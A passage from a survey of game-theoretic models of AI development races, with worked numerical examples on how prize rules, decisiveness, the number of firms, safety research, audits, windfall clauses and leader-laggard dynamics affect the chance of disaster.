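In the formula for $X$, the discounted continuation value $\delta V$ appears in the same place as the disaster cost $d$. A firm that would lose 0.184 in future profits after a disaster therefore behaves like a firm with no future that would pay a penalty of 0.184. In both cases total performance is 0.73 and the chance of disaster is 52 percent. But the firm with a future has an expected payoff of 0.329, compared with 0.145 for the other firm, because it earns future profits if there is no disaster, while the other firm only avoids the penalty.

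This equivalence follows from the structure of the payoff, and would hold for any formula for the chance of survival and any contest success function, as long as today's choices leave $V$ unchanged. If performance carries over, a firm that spends more today also improves its own position tomorrow, so its spending affects $V$ itself as well as the chance of losing it.

The same term appears in published models under other names. In Gan's race, each lab that avoids disaster keeps an enterprise value whether or not it wins. This value corresponds to $\delta V$, and in his baseline it is worth a third of the prize. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh compare the firm's problem to the economics of the value of life, in which how much mortality risk a person will accept for higher consumption depends on how good that person's life is compared with death.

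A fixed penalty and a valuable future can also work against each other, because $V$ depends on $d$. When $d = 1$, each firm loses as much from a disaster as the whole prize is worth. The last-period risk falls from 63 to 28 percent, but $V$ also falls, from 0.184 to 0.075, because a firm now expects to earn 0.358 from the prize in the last period and lose 0.283 from disasters. With $V$ so small, the first period is only slightly safer than the last, with a risk of 27 percent. The penalty still lowers the total chance of disaster from 82 to 48 percent.

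### What if there is no last period?

Adding periods to the start of the race makes the early ones safer, because more periods follow them. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $d = 0$ again, the chance of disaster is 63 percent in the last period and 53 percent in the one before it. It is 41 percent when five periods remain and 35.5 percent when ten remain.

If the race could go on forever, every period would look the same, so $V$ would have the same value on both sides of the Bellman equation:

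$$V = e^{-X}\left(\frac{1}{2} + 0.9V\right), \qquad X = \frac{1}{1 + 1.8V}.$$

The only solution is $V = 0.86$, with total performance of 0.39 and a 32 percent chance of disaster per period, about half the chance in the last period of the finite race. Even so, the chance of avoiding disaster for ten periods is 2 percent.

The 32 percent figure comes from the Markov perfect equilibrium, which isn't the only possible outcome. As with ShallowMind and ClosedAI, both firms can hold back, here by spending almost nothing on performance, if each threatens to race from then on once the other does. Holding back is worth 5 to each firm. A firm that raced instead could get at most the whole prize once and then 0.86 from the next period onward, or about 1.8 in total, so neither would do it. Low risk is therefore also possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when there is no last period, but not when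 there are only two periods.

### Does a safer technology make the race safer?

If researchers halve the danger of each unit of performance, from $h = 1$ to $h = 0.5$, the chance of disaster stays the same in both periods. Total performance in the formula is proportional to $1/h$, so the firms respond by doubling it. In the last period, $X$ rises from 1 to 2, $hX$ stays at 1, and the chance of disaster is still 63 percent. Each firm's value is also unchanged, so the first-period risk stays at 52 percent.

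Conversely, doubling $h$ halves performance and leaves the risk the same. This still holds with a disaster cost, which lowers $hX$ to a level that doesn't depend on $h$.

The offset is complete because the firms care only about the ratio of their performance levels. When both double their spending, neither gains any share, and only the danger limits them. They keep increasing performance until the danger is back where it was or they reach their budget limit. At $h = 0.5$ both firms already spend everything on performance in the last period, so further improvement in the technology does reduce the risk. At $h = 0.25$ the last-period chance of disaster is 39 percent.

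In Gan's calibrated race between three AI labs, the labs speed up when safety research improves, which offsets part of the safety gain. If safety research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the higher yields Gan tries, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. His figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the complete offset is a special case.

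### Three ways to award the prize

So far, firms have competed for a new prize in each period. Many writers on AI instead expect an early winner to keep its advantage. Suppose the winner of the first period takes both periods' prizes, with no contest in the second. A firm's chance of winning the first period is still its share of total performance. In the second period, the winner has no rival and no reason to spend on performance, so that period carries no risk.

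To compare the rules, let $R$ be the total amount the firms are competing for in the current period, and let $L$ be what each of them would lose in a disaster. The same reasoning as before gives

$$X = \frac{R}{2hL}.$$

With a new prize each period, $R$ is 1 and $L$ is 0.684 in the first period. What a firm would lose includes 0.184 from the last period. Firms are not competing for that part yet, so it makes them careful without giving them a reason to race. When the first winner keeps the market, $R$ is 2, and $L$ is 1 because each firm has an even chance of winning. Total performance is then 1 instead of 0.73, and the chance of disaster in the first period rises from 52 to 63 percent.

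Under the third rule, firms compete for a single prize at the end of the last period, and performance from both periods counts toward it. Each firm therefore cares only about its accumulated performance. The probability of surviving both periods is $e^{-h(X_1 + X_2)}$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the total performance the firms add in each period, so the danger also depends only on the sum. This makes the game equivalent to the one-period game, with a total performance of 1 and a 63 percent chance of disaster.

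| Prize rule | First period | Last period | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prize each period | 52% | 63% | 82% |
| First winner keeps the market | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| One final prize, performance accumulates | 39% if spread evenly | 39% if spread evenly | 63% |

The last-period figures are for races that have survived the first period. The final prize is worth 1 and the permanent prize is worth 2, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison because, without a disaster cost, changing the size of a prize changes $R$ and $L$ in the same proportion.

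A permanent prize thus makes the first period more dangerous but the race as a whole safer. The racers compete for both periods' profits in the first period, and after that nobody has a reason to take risks. This depends on the winner being safe once it has won. If the winner went on developing alone, with a 52 percent chance of disaster in the last period, the total chance of disaster would be 82 percent, the same as with a new prize each period. If the winner took more risk than that, the permanent prize would be more dangerous than a new one each period.

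With one final prize, the equilibrium doesn't determine when the firms work on performance. If they do all of it in one period, all of the danger falls in that period. Schmitt, Shupp and colleagues (2004), in *Multi-period rent-seeking contests with carryover*, studied a related contest without a disaster, where effort improves a player's chance of winning both now and later. In their theory, players move effort from later periods to earlier ones, but total effort is the same as in a contest with no carryover. Their players have a reason to start early that the firms here lack, because early effort also helps them win a prize in that period.

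### Does caring more about the future help?

Patience makes the firms more careful when there is a new prize each period, but it can make them less careful when the first winner keeps the market. With $d = 1$, raising $\delta$ from 0 to 1 takes the firms from ignoring the last period to counting it in full. The first-period chance of disaster then falls slightly, from 28 to 27 percent, with a new prize each period, but rises from 28 to 39 percent with a permanent prize. The first winner of a permanent prize also gets the future profits, so a firm that values those profits more has more reason to race.

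Economists who study war and litigation have found the same reversal. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, attribute this to the lasting effects of winning. A battle or court ruling strengthens the winner for years, whereas a settlement leaves both sides about as strong as before and still paying for armies or lawyers. If the loser is eliminated, the winner no longer has those costs, and the loser can't punish it later. In their model, the parties fight rather than settle when they care enough about the future.

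Conflict in that work harms the parties but doesn't threaten to destroy everything they are fighting over. Conflict in the constructed race does, so a larger future prize increases what each firm could win and what it could lose in the same proportion. This is why patience has no effect on the first-period risk under a permanent prize when $d = 0$.

### Which results depend on the formulas?

If performance is what creates the danger, a firm with more to lose in a disaster never chooses more performance in response to a given choice by its rival. This holds for any contest success function. The percentages are less general. The one-period case solved by hand from the model of Jensen and colleagues also had two firms, the same rule for winning and no disaster cost, but its chance of disaster was 28 percent rather than 63.

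Changing decisiveness alone can greatly affect the last-period risk. The risk rises to 86 percent if the shares depend on the squares of the performance levels, and drops to 39 percent if they depend on the square roots.

The equal totals for the permanent and the final prize depend on the exponential, which makes dangers add up over time. If the danger in each period instead rose with the square of that period's performance, spreading the work evenly would be safer than doing it all at once.

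The complete offset is more fragile still. Suppose the chance of winning depends on the difference between the performance levels, as in the logit formula that Gan uses for arrival dates, so that firm $i$'s chance is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{kx_i}}{e^{kx_1} + e^{kx_2}}.$$

Here $k$ measures how much a given lead is worth. In the last period, with no disaster cost, the firms spend their whole budgets on performance if $k$ is greater than $2h$ and nothing if it is smaller. If $k = 3$ and $h = 1$, both firms spend everything on performance and the chance of disaster is 86 percent. If $h$ rises to 2, neither spends anything on performance and there is no risk. Doubling the danger of the technology therefore eliminates the risk under this formula, while it made no difference to the risk under the original one.

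## How do the prize and the number of firms affect risk?

Writers on AI often call the race winner-takes-all, which can mean several things. It can mean that a small lead nearly guarantees victory, that there is a single prize which the winner doesn't have to share, or that whoever wins now also collects the profits of later years.

A race can have one of these features without the others. Suppose a government awards a permanent monopoly by lottery among all firms that have a working product by some distant date. One firm gets the whole market, but no firm has a reason to hurry. In a market where customers switch to the best system every year, a firm with a small lead might make nearly all of this year's sales but none of next year's.

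The one-period model of Armstrong and colleagues has a single prize and the greatest possible decisiveness. The model of Jensen and colleagues also has a single prize but is less decisive. In Gan's model, decisiveness is adjustable, and a lab that loses the prize keeps its enterprise value. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no prize, only profits that both firms earn during the race.

The single-prize models include whatever winning is worth in later years in the prize, without specifying how long the advantage lasts. They can be used to work out how hard firms race today, but not whether the danger continues afterwards, which decided the comparison between prize rules in the two-period example. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that first-mover advantages can also make firms deploy too early, while firms may also wait too long so that they can learn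 from their rivals' experience.

### A decisive contest with an unknown danger threshold

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, isolates the effect of decisiveness. Each of $N$ players chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, $x_i$. Looser restrictions cost nothing and make the technology stronger. But there is a threshold that nobody knows in advance, and a disaster hits everyone if any player exceeds it. If $x_{\max}$ is the loosest choice and $F(x_{\max})$ the chance that it is over the threshold, player $i$ expects

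$$U_i = \big[1 - F(x_{\max})\big]\,\frac{x_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j x_j^{\alpha}}\,w_i - F(x_{\max}).$$

A disaster is worth $-1$, losing is worth 0 and winning is worth $w_i$. The exponent $\alpha$ measures decisiveness. At $\alpha = 0$ the winner is chosen at random, and as $\alpha$ grows the strongest player becomes almost certain to win.

The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. Any other player can loosen its restrictions a little and improve its chances of winning without adding risk. So in every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some value winning far more than others. The player that values winning most determines which common levels are possible, because it is the first to gain by loosening its restrictions further. If three cautious developers compete with an eager one, all four choose a level that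 the eager one will accept.

There is always an equilibrium in which no player has restrictions. If everyone else has dropped theirs, a player that keeps its own falls behind without making anyone safer. Safer equilibria may also exist, and Polborn notes that players would reach the safest one if they moved one after another.

When the chance of disaster rises in proportion to $x$, Polborn finds that the lowest risk at which nobody gains from a small change is

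$$F = \left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1 + w/N}{\alpha w}\right]^{-1}.$$

The formula no longer contains the danger per unit of $x$. As in the two-period example with ratio-based winning chances, players fully offset any improvement in the technology's safety by loosening their restrictions.

Suppose $w = 0.1$, so that each player fears a disaster ten times as much as it values winning. With two players, the chance of disaster is 6.7 percent at $\alpha = 3$ and 41.7 percent at $\alpha = 30$. For any prize, however small, there is a level of decisiveness above which everybody drops all restrictions. So developers may not be careful even if they fear a disaster much more than they want to win.

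Adding players makes this race safer. At $\alpha = 30$, the formula gives a 32 percent chance of disaster with five players and 21 percent with ten. These figures are too low, because the formula doesn't rule out large changes in a player's restrictions. With ten players at 21 percent, one player would gain by loosening its restrictions by a further 10 percent, because its chance of winning would rise from 10 to 66 percent while the chance of disaster would rise only to 23 percent. Ruling out such jumps as well raises the lowest possible risk to about 38 percent for five players and 34 percent for ten. The race is still riskiest with two players in this example, though by a smaller margin than the formula gives.

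With more rivals, a small extra lead is less likely to decide who wins, but a disaster is just as bad for each player. A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it takes no risk. Polborn proves the result for small changes whenever the prize is worth no more than the loss from a disaster.

### More firms, the same resources

Polborn reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors in a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it. Above a critical number of firms, all of them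 race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

A small example with the same ingredients shows how this can happen. Its formulas are illustrative and simpler than a full model of the industry. Each firm has resources $R$ and puts a share $a_i$ of them into speed, which gives it a chance of $a_iR$ per year of reaching the goal. The firm that gets there first causes a disaster with probability $a_i$, so spending everything on safety removes the danger and spending nothing on it makes disaster certain. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm $d$. With a discount rate of $\rho$, firm $i$'s value is

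$$V_i = \frac{a_iR\,\big[1 - a_i(1+d)\big] - \sum_{j \neq i} a_jR\cdot a_j d}{\rho + \sum_j a_jR}.$$

The numerator contains what the firm expects if it gets there first and what it expects to lose if a rival does. The denominator is the one from the patent race of Lee and Wilde. When all firms are alike, each one's best choice is

$$a = \frac{1 - V}{2(1+d)}.$$

The less a firm expects to gain from the race, the more of its resources it puts into speed, because it has less reason to wait for a later but safer arrival.

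Suppose $d = 1$, the discount rate is 5 percent a year, and the whole industry would have a 50 percent yearly rate of success if it put everything into speed. Dividing the same resources among more firms gives these results:

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Average wait | What a firm expects when somebody reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.8 years | 0.71 |
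| 2 | 22.1% | 9.0 years | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 8.0 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27.3% | 7.3 years | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29.1% | 6.9 years | −0.22 |

The last column includes each firm's equal chance of winning. It reaches zero at $2 + 1/d$ firms, which is three here. With five firms, the value of being in the race is about −0.09, so each would be better off if nobody ever reached the goal. But a firm that put nothing into speed would get −0.19, because the other four would carry on and could still cause a disaster that hurts it. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that firms keep going because they suffer from a disaster whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

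The critical number also determines whether richer firms are safer. In the example, doubling each firm's resources brings the end of the race closer. With two firms, each expects to gain from the end, so its value rises and it puts a smaller share of its resources into speed. The chance of disaster falls from 22.1 to 21.4 percent. With ten firms, each expects to lose, so bringing the end closer makes it worse off, and the chance of disaster rises from 29.1 to 29.9 percent. With three firms, the chance of disaster doesn't change. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal in their model, where more resources per firm always speed up arrival, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

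This makes it less clear that limiting computing power is good policy. A government facing two or three developers might do better to leave them well funded than to tax them. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The same account says a cautious public project could also help by giving private firms a less dangerous rival.

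More competitors help in Polborn's earlier model and do harm in this example, largely because the two differ in whose technology can cause the disaster. In the example only the winner's can, so a firm with nine equal rivals bears the consequences of its own carelessness in one case out of ten. In the earlier model, a player that goes further than the others endangers everybody, including itself, whether it wins or not. Adding a competitor to the earlier model also doesn't take resources away from anyone. Both results can be right, and neither gives a general rule about how many developers there should be.

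### Four hurdles for slowing down

Gan tries to work out how much of a race comes from competition for the prize and how much from the hazard externality, the danger each lab adds for the others. A lab that puts a larger share of its compute into capability research adds danger by arriving earlier, but gets its payoff sooner and has a better chance of winning the prize.

His central quantity is the value of a month, $M$, defined as how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. In his baseline, $M$ falls as labs slow down, so they keep slowing until $M$ reaches a threshold below which another month isn't worth the wait. The threshold depends on who decides and what they take into account.

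Take one of $N$ identical labs. If it arrives a month earlier, it adds $M$ to the hazard from its own system, which makes up one $N$th of the industry's hazard. The cost it counts is therefore $M/N$. It gains $\rho$, the monthly discount rate, because the payoff comes sooner. It also gains a better chance at the prize, which is worth $\kappa\phi(N-1)/N$. Here $\kappa$ is the decisiveness of the contest, and $\phi$ is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to have at the end. Setting cost equal to gain and multiplying by $N$ gives the racing hurdle,

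$$M = N\rho + \kappa(N-1)\phi.$$

A common rule that moves all labs together would leave their relative positions unchanged and count the whole hazard, so its hurdle is only $\rho$. Removing either the contest or the externality gives the two cases in between:

| Situation | Hurdle | Percent a month | Research share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing labs | $N\rho + \kappa(N-1)\phi$ | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
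| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | $\rho + \kappa(N-1)\phi/N$ | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | $N\rho$ | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | $\rho$ | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

With three labs, the racing labs finish in 18 months and the common rule takes 69 months. Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk, and removing the contest alone eliminates 63 of them, or 91 percent of the gap. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two orders is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the hazard that labs ignore multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger is in effect three times as responsive to every private reason for speed, including the prize.

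Adding labs raises the racing hurdle. Two labs would put 11 percent of their compute into research and run a 53 percent risk. Four would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and run an 81 percent risk. This calculation assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each additional lab adds its own hazard instead, each lab may do less research, but total risk still rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan computes, from one lab to five.

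In the model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each lab's research then advances the whole industry, so the lab weighs the entire hazard against the entire gain. Labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This is a limiting case, because a lab that publishes after a few months still gets a head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

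### How much of this comes from the inputs?

Gan assumed that labs race with half of their compute in research and chose $\kappa$, which sets how decisive the market for AI is, to produce that result rather than measuring it. In his baseline, a lab with a one-year head start on two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. He points out that the contest's large share of the hurdle follows mostly from choosing $\kappa$ this way, because racing at the assumed speed requires a hurdle of 8.3 percent, discounting and the externality supply 0.75 percent, and the contest has to supply the rest.

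The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the estimate that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 percent are all judgments from the AI Futures Project. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 44 percent on average over both orders, so the externality becomes the larger cause. If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of $\kappa$ fits, because discounting and the externality alone would make the labs go faster than assumed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent, although the survey question is not about a race at full speed.

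The fit also fails if a full-speed race takes less than about 13 months. This is plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. Keeping $\kappa$ at its baseline value avoids the problem. The labs then go to the upper limit in a nine-month race, and removing the contest first still closes 91 percent of the gap.

Changing $\kappa$ has a large effect on the risk. If the contest is half as decisive, racing labs cut research to about 8 percent and the risk drops to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share has much the same effect, because $\kappa$ and the prize's share affect the hurdle only through their product. The direction of these results seems fairly robust within the model, but the 91 percent figure is much less robust and is not a finding about actual companies.

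### Do safety requirements make labs race faster?

On September 29, 2026, the White House and six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord. Under it, each company is to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Gan uses his model to ask what such audits could achieve if they made labs spend more on safety but left each lab free to choose its speed.

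If the audits raise every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the racing labs raise research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra compute from their customers. The risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If research stayed at 50 percent, the risk would be about 46 percent by Gan's formulas, so faster racing cancels roughly a quarter of the gain. The cancelled share is about the same when safety rises only to 10 percent. Labs still end up safer in both cases, so the requirement is worth having on these numbers. But under a common rule on speed, the same 25 percent safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

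The labs speed up because extra safety knowledge lowers the value of a month at any given speed, while the prize for arriving first remains as attractive. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. This follows almost directly from his assumption that audits cannot affect the research share. The conclusion doesn't apply to an auditor who could delay a release, and his equations don't cover how well audits detect problems.

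A promise by one lab to slow down reduces the risk more, but not by a great deal. If one of the three labs drops to the common-rule share of 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments, since rivals in their model respond to a credible one by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what losers keep, and by speeding up if it is small. His baseline lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a small cut produces no response.

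### Would firms agree to share the prize?

Making winning worth less also weakens the contest. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers sign a windfall clause, a promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add this promise to the Armstrong model, in which $e$ is the enmity between teams.

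The winner gives away a share $\tau$ of the prize. How much the firms mind this depends on what they think of the recipients. Let $e_w$ be the enmity towards the donations: at 0 they are as good as keeping the money, and at 1 they are as bad as a disaster. The winner's prize is then worth $1 - \tau e_w$ instead of 1, and firms behave as if the enmity between them were

$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_w}.$$

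At $\tau = 1$ the winner keeps nothing, so $e'$ is zero. Winning and losing are equally good, so no firm has a reason to cut corners.

Firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race without it would be worse for them. With two firms, $e = 0.5$ and capabilities spread between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If both pledge everything before they know who is ahead, there is no disaster and each expects $1 - e_w$, so they gain as long as $e_w$ is below 0.42. With five firms, the race is more dangerous and each expects only 0.33, so they would sign at any $e_w$ up to 0.67. This limit is higher than their enmity towards each other. Because the clause removes the danger, they would sign even if they preferred a rival's victory to the donations.

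Bova and colleagues find that a leader that knows it is ahead is usually still willing to pledge part of the prize. A leader with a close rival has to cut its own safety to stay in front, so it has a lot to gain from a less intense race. If it would otherwise be safe with probability 0.5, and $e_w$ is 0.4, pledging 62.5 percent of the prize is enough to make full safety its best choice, and raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.75. Firms that don't know their positions would have to pledge the whole prize to guarantee full safety, since they can't tailor the pledge to the size of the lead. In the two-firm example, the highest acceptable $e_w$ rises on average from 0.42 to 0.59 once capabilities are known.

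Knowing who leads weakens agreement when enmity is high, especially with many firms. For five firms with full enmity, the average limit falls from 0.93 to 0.78. Before the firms know their positions, each expects so little from the race that almost any pledge is an improvement. Afterwards, one may find that it has a comfortable lead and so has less to gain from a pledge. If its lead is large enough to win even with full safety precautions, it gains nothing by signing and would give up part of the prize.

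These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the added safety without signing. They also assume that the winner pays what it owes, but O'Keefe and colleagues worried that the windfall might make a company powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce payment.

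## Do leaders or laggards take more risk?

In a one-period race, one firm can be stronger than another, but no firm can fall behind and then catch up. For races of this kind, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, find no robust basis for the common assumption among economists that uneven contests make everyone try less hard. In one class of widely used models, differences between contestants can raise total effort as easily as lower it.

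In a race with several periods, a laggard can wait in the hope of catching up, drop out and save its money, or gamble. The leader has to guess which the laggard will choose.

### Wait, or deploy now?

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete for a lasting strategic advantage, such as one from a new weapon. Each state's technical knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level. Each state sees both levels, then decides whether to wait or deploy the technology. A state that deploys also chooses which version to deploy.

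No state can deploy a version above its level of knowledge. A state at level 1 has only the level-1 version, which is at the limit of its knowledge. A state at level 2 can deploy the level-2 version, which it has only just learned to build, or the less capable level-1 version, which it now understands well and can use more safely. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk.

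Below level 3, an attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy in the same period, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally capable, a coin toss decides which goes first. The winner gets 0, the loser gets $-e$, where $e$ is again the enmity between the states, and a disaster gives both $-1$. These are the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues with 1 subtracted.

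Suppose that a state expects to lose $L$ on average if it waits, and that its rival is waiting this period. If the state deploys, it causes a disaster with probability $\delta$ and achieves nothing with probability $f$. Its expected loss is then $\delta + fL$, which is less than $L$ when

$$(1-f)\,L > \delta.$$

A state's position affects both sides of this condition. A laggard will probably lose if it waits, so its $L$ is large, but its $\delta$ is also larger because it barely understands the only version it has.

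When both states are at level 2 and both wait until one masters the technology, each loses half the time, so $L = e/2$. Neither will then deploy the well-understood version as long as $e(1-f) \leq 2\delta$, so with low enough enmity the race ends without any danger.

### A laggard that still has a chance

These numbers are illustrative but satisfy the model's assumptions. Each state has a 10 percent chance per period of learning more. The level-1 version achieves nothing half the time, whoever deploys it. A laggard that deploys it has a 25 percent chance of winning and a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. A state at level 2 that deploys the level-1 version has a 49 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Deploying the level-2 version gives a 50 percent chance of winning and a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster.

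| Enmity | Leader, while ahead | Laggard, while behind | Chance the race ends in disaster, one state ahead | Same, both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Deploys level 1 | Waits | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 0.55 | Deploys level 1 | Deploys level 1 | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 0.7 | Deploys level 2 | Deploys level 1 | 34.8% | 1.9% |

At low enmity, the laggard would rather lose than run a 25 percent risk of disaster, but above an enmity of about 0.52, it prefers to take the risk. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands, and it becomes much more careful.

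The leader's position is the same in all three rows, but at an enmity of 0.7 the leader switches to the dangerous level-2 version because the laggard is about to deploy. The level-2 version goes first and ends the race three times out of four before the laggard can act, whereas with the level-1 version the laggard would go first half the time. The leader therefore causes much of the danger itself while trying to preempt a danger from its rival.

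Stafford, Trager and Dafoe show that, under certain conditions, a close race is safer than an uneven one only if enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a good enough chance of working. If either is low, the laggard waits, and the danger rises once it has caught up and both states start deploying. So helping a laggard could make the race safer or more dangerous. Helping a leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up could also make it safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe don't recommend either kind of help as a general policy, partly because reducing enmity never raises the lowest risk the states can reach in equilibrium. Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard holds back in return.

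### How can safety research make a race more dangerous?

In the earlier two-period example, firms responded to a safer technology by racing harder, which exactly cancelled the benefit. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the response can outweigh the benefit, because players choose between separate versions of the technology and may jump from a fairly safe one to a dangerous one.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is ahead, and a state at level 2 has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster whenever it deploys the level-1 version. Only the danger of deploying at the limit of one's knowledge varies. If this danger is above roughly 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. Working out the formulas gives a 3.7 percent chance that the race ends in disaster, all of it from cases where the laggard catches up.

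Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but the leader now deploys the level-1 version, and the chance of disaster is about 9 percent. The leader's safer version is as dangerous as before, but two tied states would now both deploy the level-2 version, so the leader wants to end the race before its rival catches up.

When the danger of deploying the most capable version is below 17 percent, both states deploy the most capable version they have at every stage. Researchers who reduced this danger from 25 to 16 percent would therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from 3.7 to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements would then lower that chance, because neither state has a more dangerous version to switch to. But in this example, even making the most capable version as safe as the restrained one would leave a 5 percent chance of disaster, which is still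 above the original 3.7 percent.

Greater enmity makes the race more dangerous but safety research more reliably helpful. At an enmity of 0.6, the states deploy their most capable versions as long as the danger is below about 30 percent. The chance of disaster peaks at about 33 percent, compared with 18 percent at an enmity of 0.3. Bitter rivals would deploy dangerous versions anyway, so making those versions safer helps over a wider range. For milder rivals, a small safety advance may only remove their reason to hold back.

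These figures assume that the players settle on the equilibrium with the lowest risk, but they could settle on a riskier one. In a preliminary 2022 draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find similar patterns with more than two players, and when even the highest level of knowledge carries some risk. The patterns also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, although the leader then has no reason to preempt its rival's disaster.

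### Giving up or gambling

Waiting is free in that model, so a laggard can't save money by leaving the race. In most contests effort is costly, and a laggard may decide catching up isn't worth it. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

*Dynamic Contests* (Konrad, 2010) analyzes contests that consist of several battles. In a simple case, the first player to win two battles gets a prize of 1, and each player's chance of winning a battle equals their share of the total effort in it. If each player has won one battle, the next is an ordinary one-period contest, in which each puts in effort of 0.25 and expects to gain 0.25 net of that effort.

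After one player has won the first battle, the leader gets 1 if it wins again and expects 0.25 if it loses, so the second battle is worth 0.75 to it. The laggard would gain only the right to fight a deciding battle that requires heavy spending, and that right is worth 0.25. The laggard therefore spends about 0.05 and the leader about 0.14. Each player spends about 0.16 in the first battle, because the winner can take the rest of the contest with little spending.

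Effort is higher when the players are level and drops when one pulls ahead. If the player who spends more on a battle always wins it, the laggard gives up after losing the first one, and the players spend as much on that battle, on average, as the whole prize is worth. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) extends the analysis to a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead. A laggard gives up once the gap is large enough, even if the leader still needs many more victories.

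Laggards don't always give up, however. *Keep on Fighting* (Clark, Nilssen and Sand, 2014) studies a series of contests in which winning one brings an advantage in the next. At some stage the laggard's expected effort is higher than the leader's, most likely when the laggard is far behind or the series is nearly over. In the experiment in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), a lead reduced later bids only once it was fairly big, and by less than the theory predicts. Participants also tended to bid more if they had already spent more, especially when they were behind.

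A laggard can also change how it competes. *Hail Mary Pass* models two contestants who pay a running cost for as long as they stay in the race. Each can make steady progress or take a risky path, on which progress is partly random. The leader has a constant chance per unit of time of finishing and taking the prize. The laggard can't finish until it overtakes the leader.

If the laggard plays safe, the leader can play safe too and keep its lead, so the laggard pays its costs and never wins. A laggard that stays in the race must therefore gamble, even if the risky path is slower on average. It drops out once it falls too far behind. Without the risky path, even a tiny lead would drive it out at once, as in some older patent-race models.

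Whether the leader takes the risky path depends on how fast that path is on average. Suppose the leader has a 20 percent yearly rate of finishing, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the prize is worth ten years of costs. Suppose also that the random part of a year's progress on the risky path has a standard deviation of one ordinary year's progress. By the paper's formulas, the leader always takes the risky path if it is at least 17 percent faster on average than the safe one, and never takes it if it is no faster.

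Between these values, the leader takes the risky path only when the laggard is close to quitting. If that path is 10 percent faster, for example, the leader takes it once about ten more months of ordinary progress would make the laggard quit. A lucky result then makes the laggard quit right away, and the leader is still well ahead if the result is unlucky. This is another kind of preemption, in which the leader tries to drive the laggard out before it can catch up.

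A larger prize keeps laggards in the race longer. If the risky path is 25 percent faster in the same example, a laggard quits when it is 1.7 years of ordinary progress behind. If the prize is twice as large, the laggard stays until it is 2.9 years behind.

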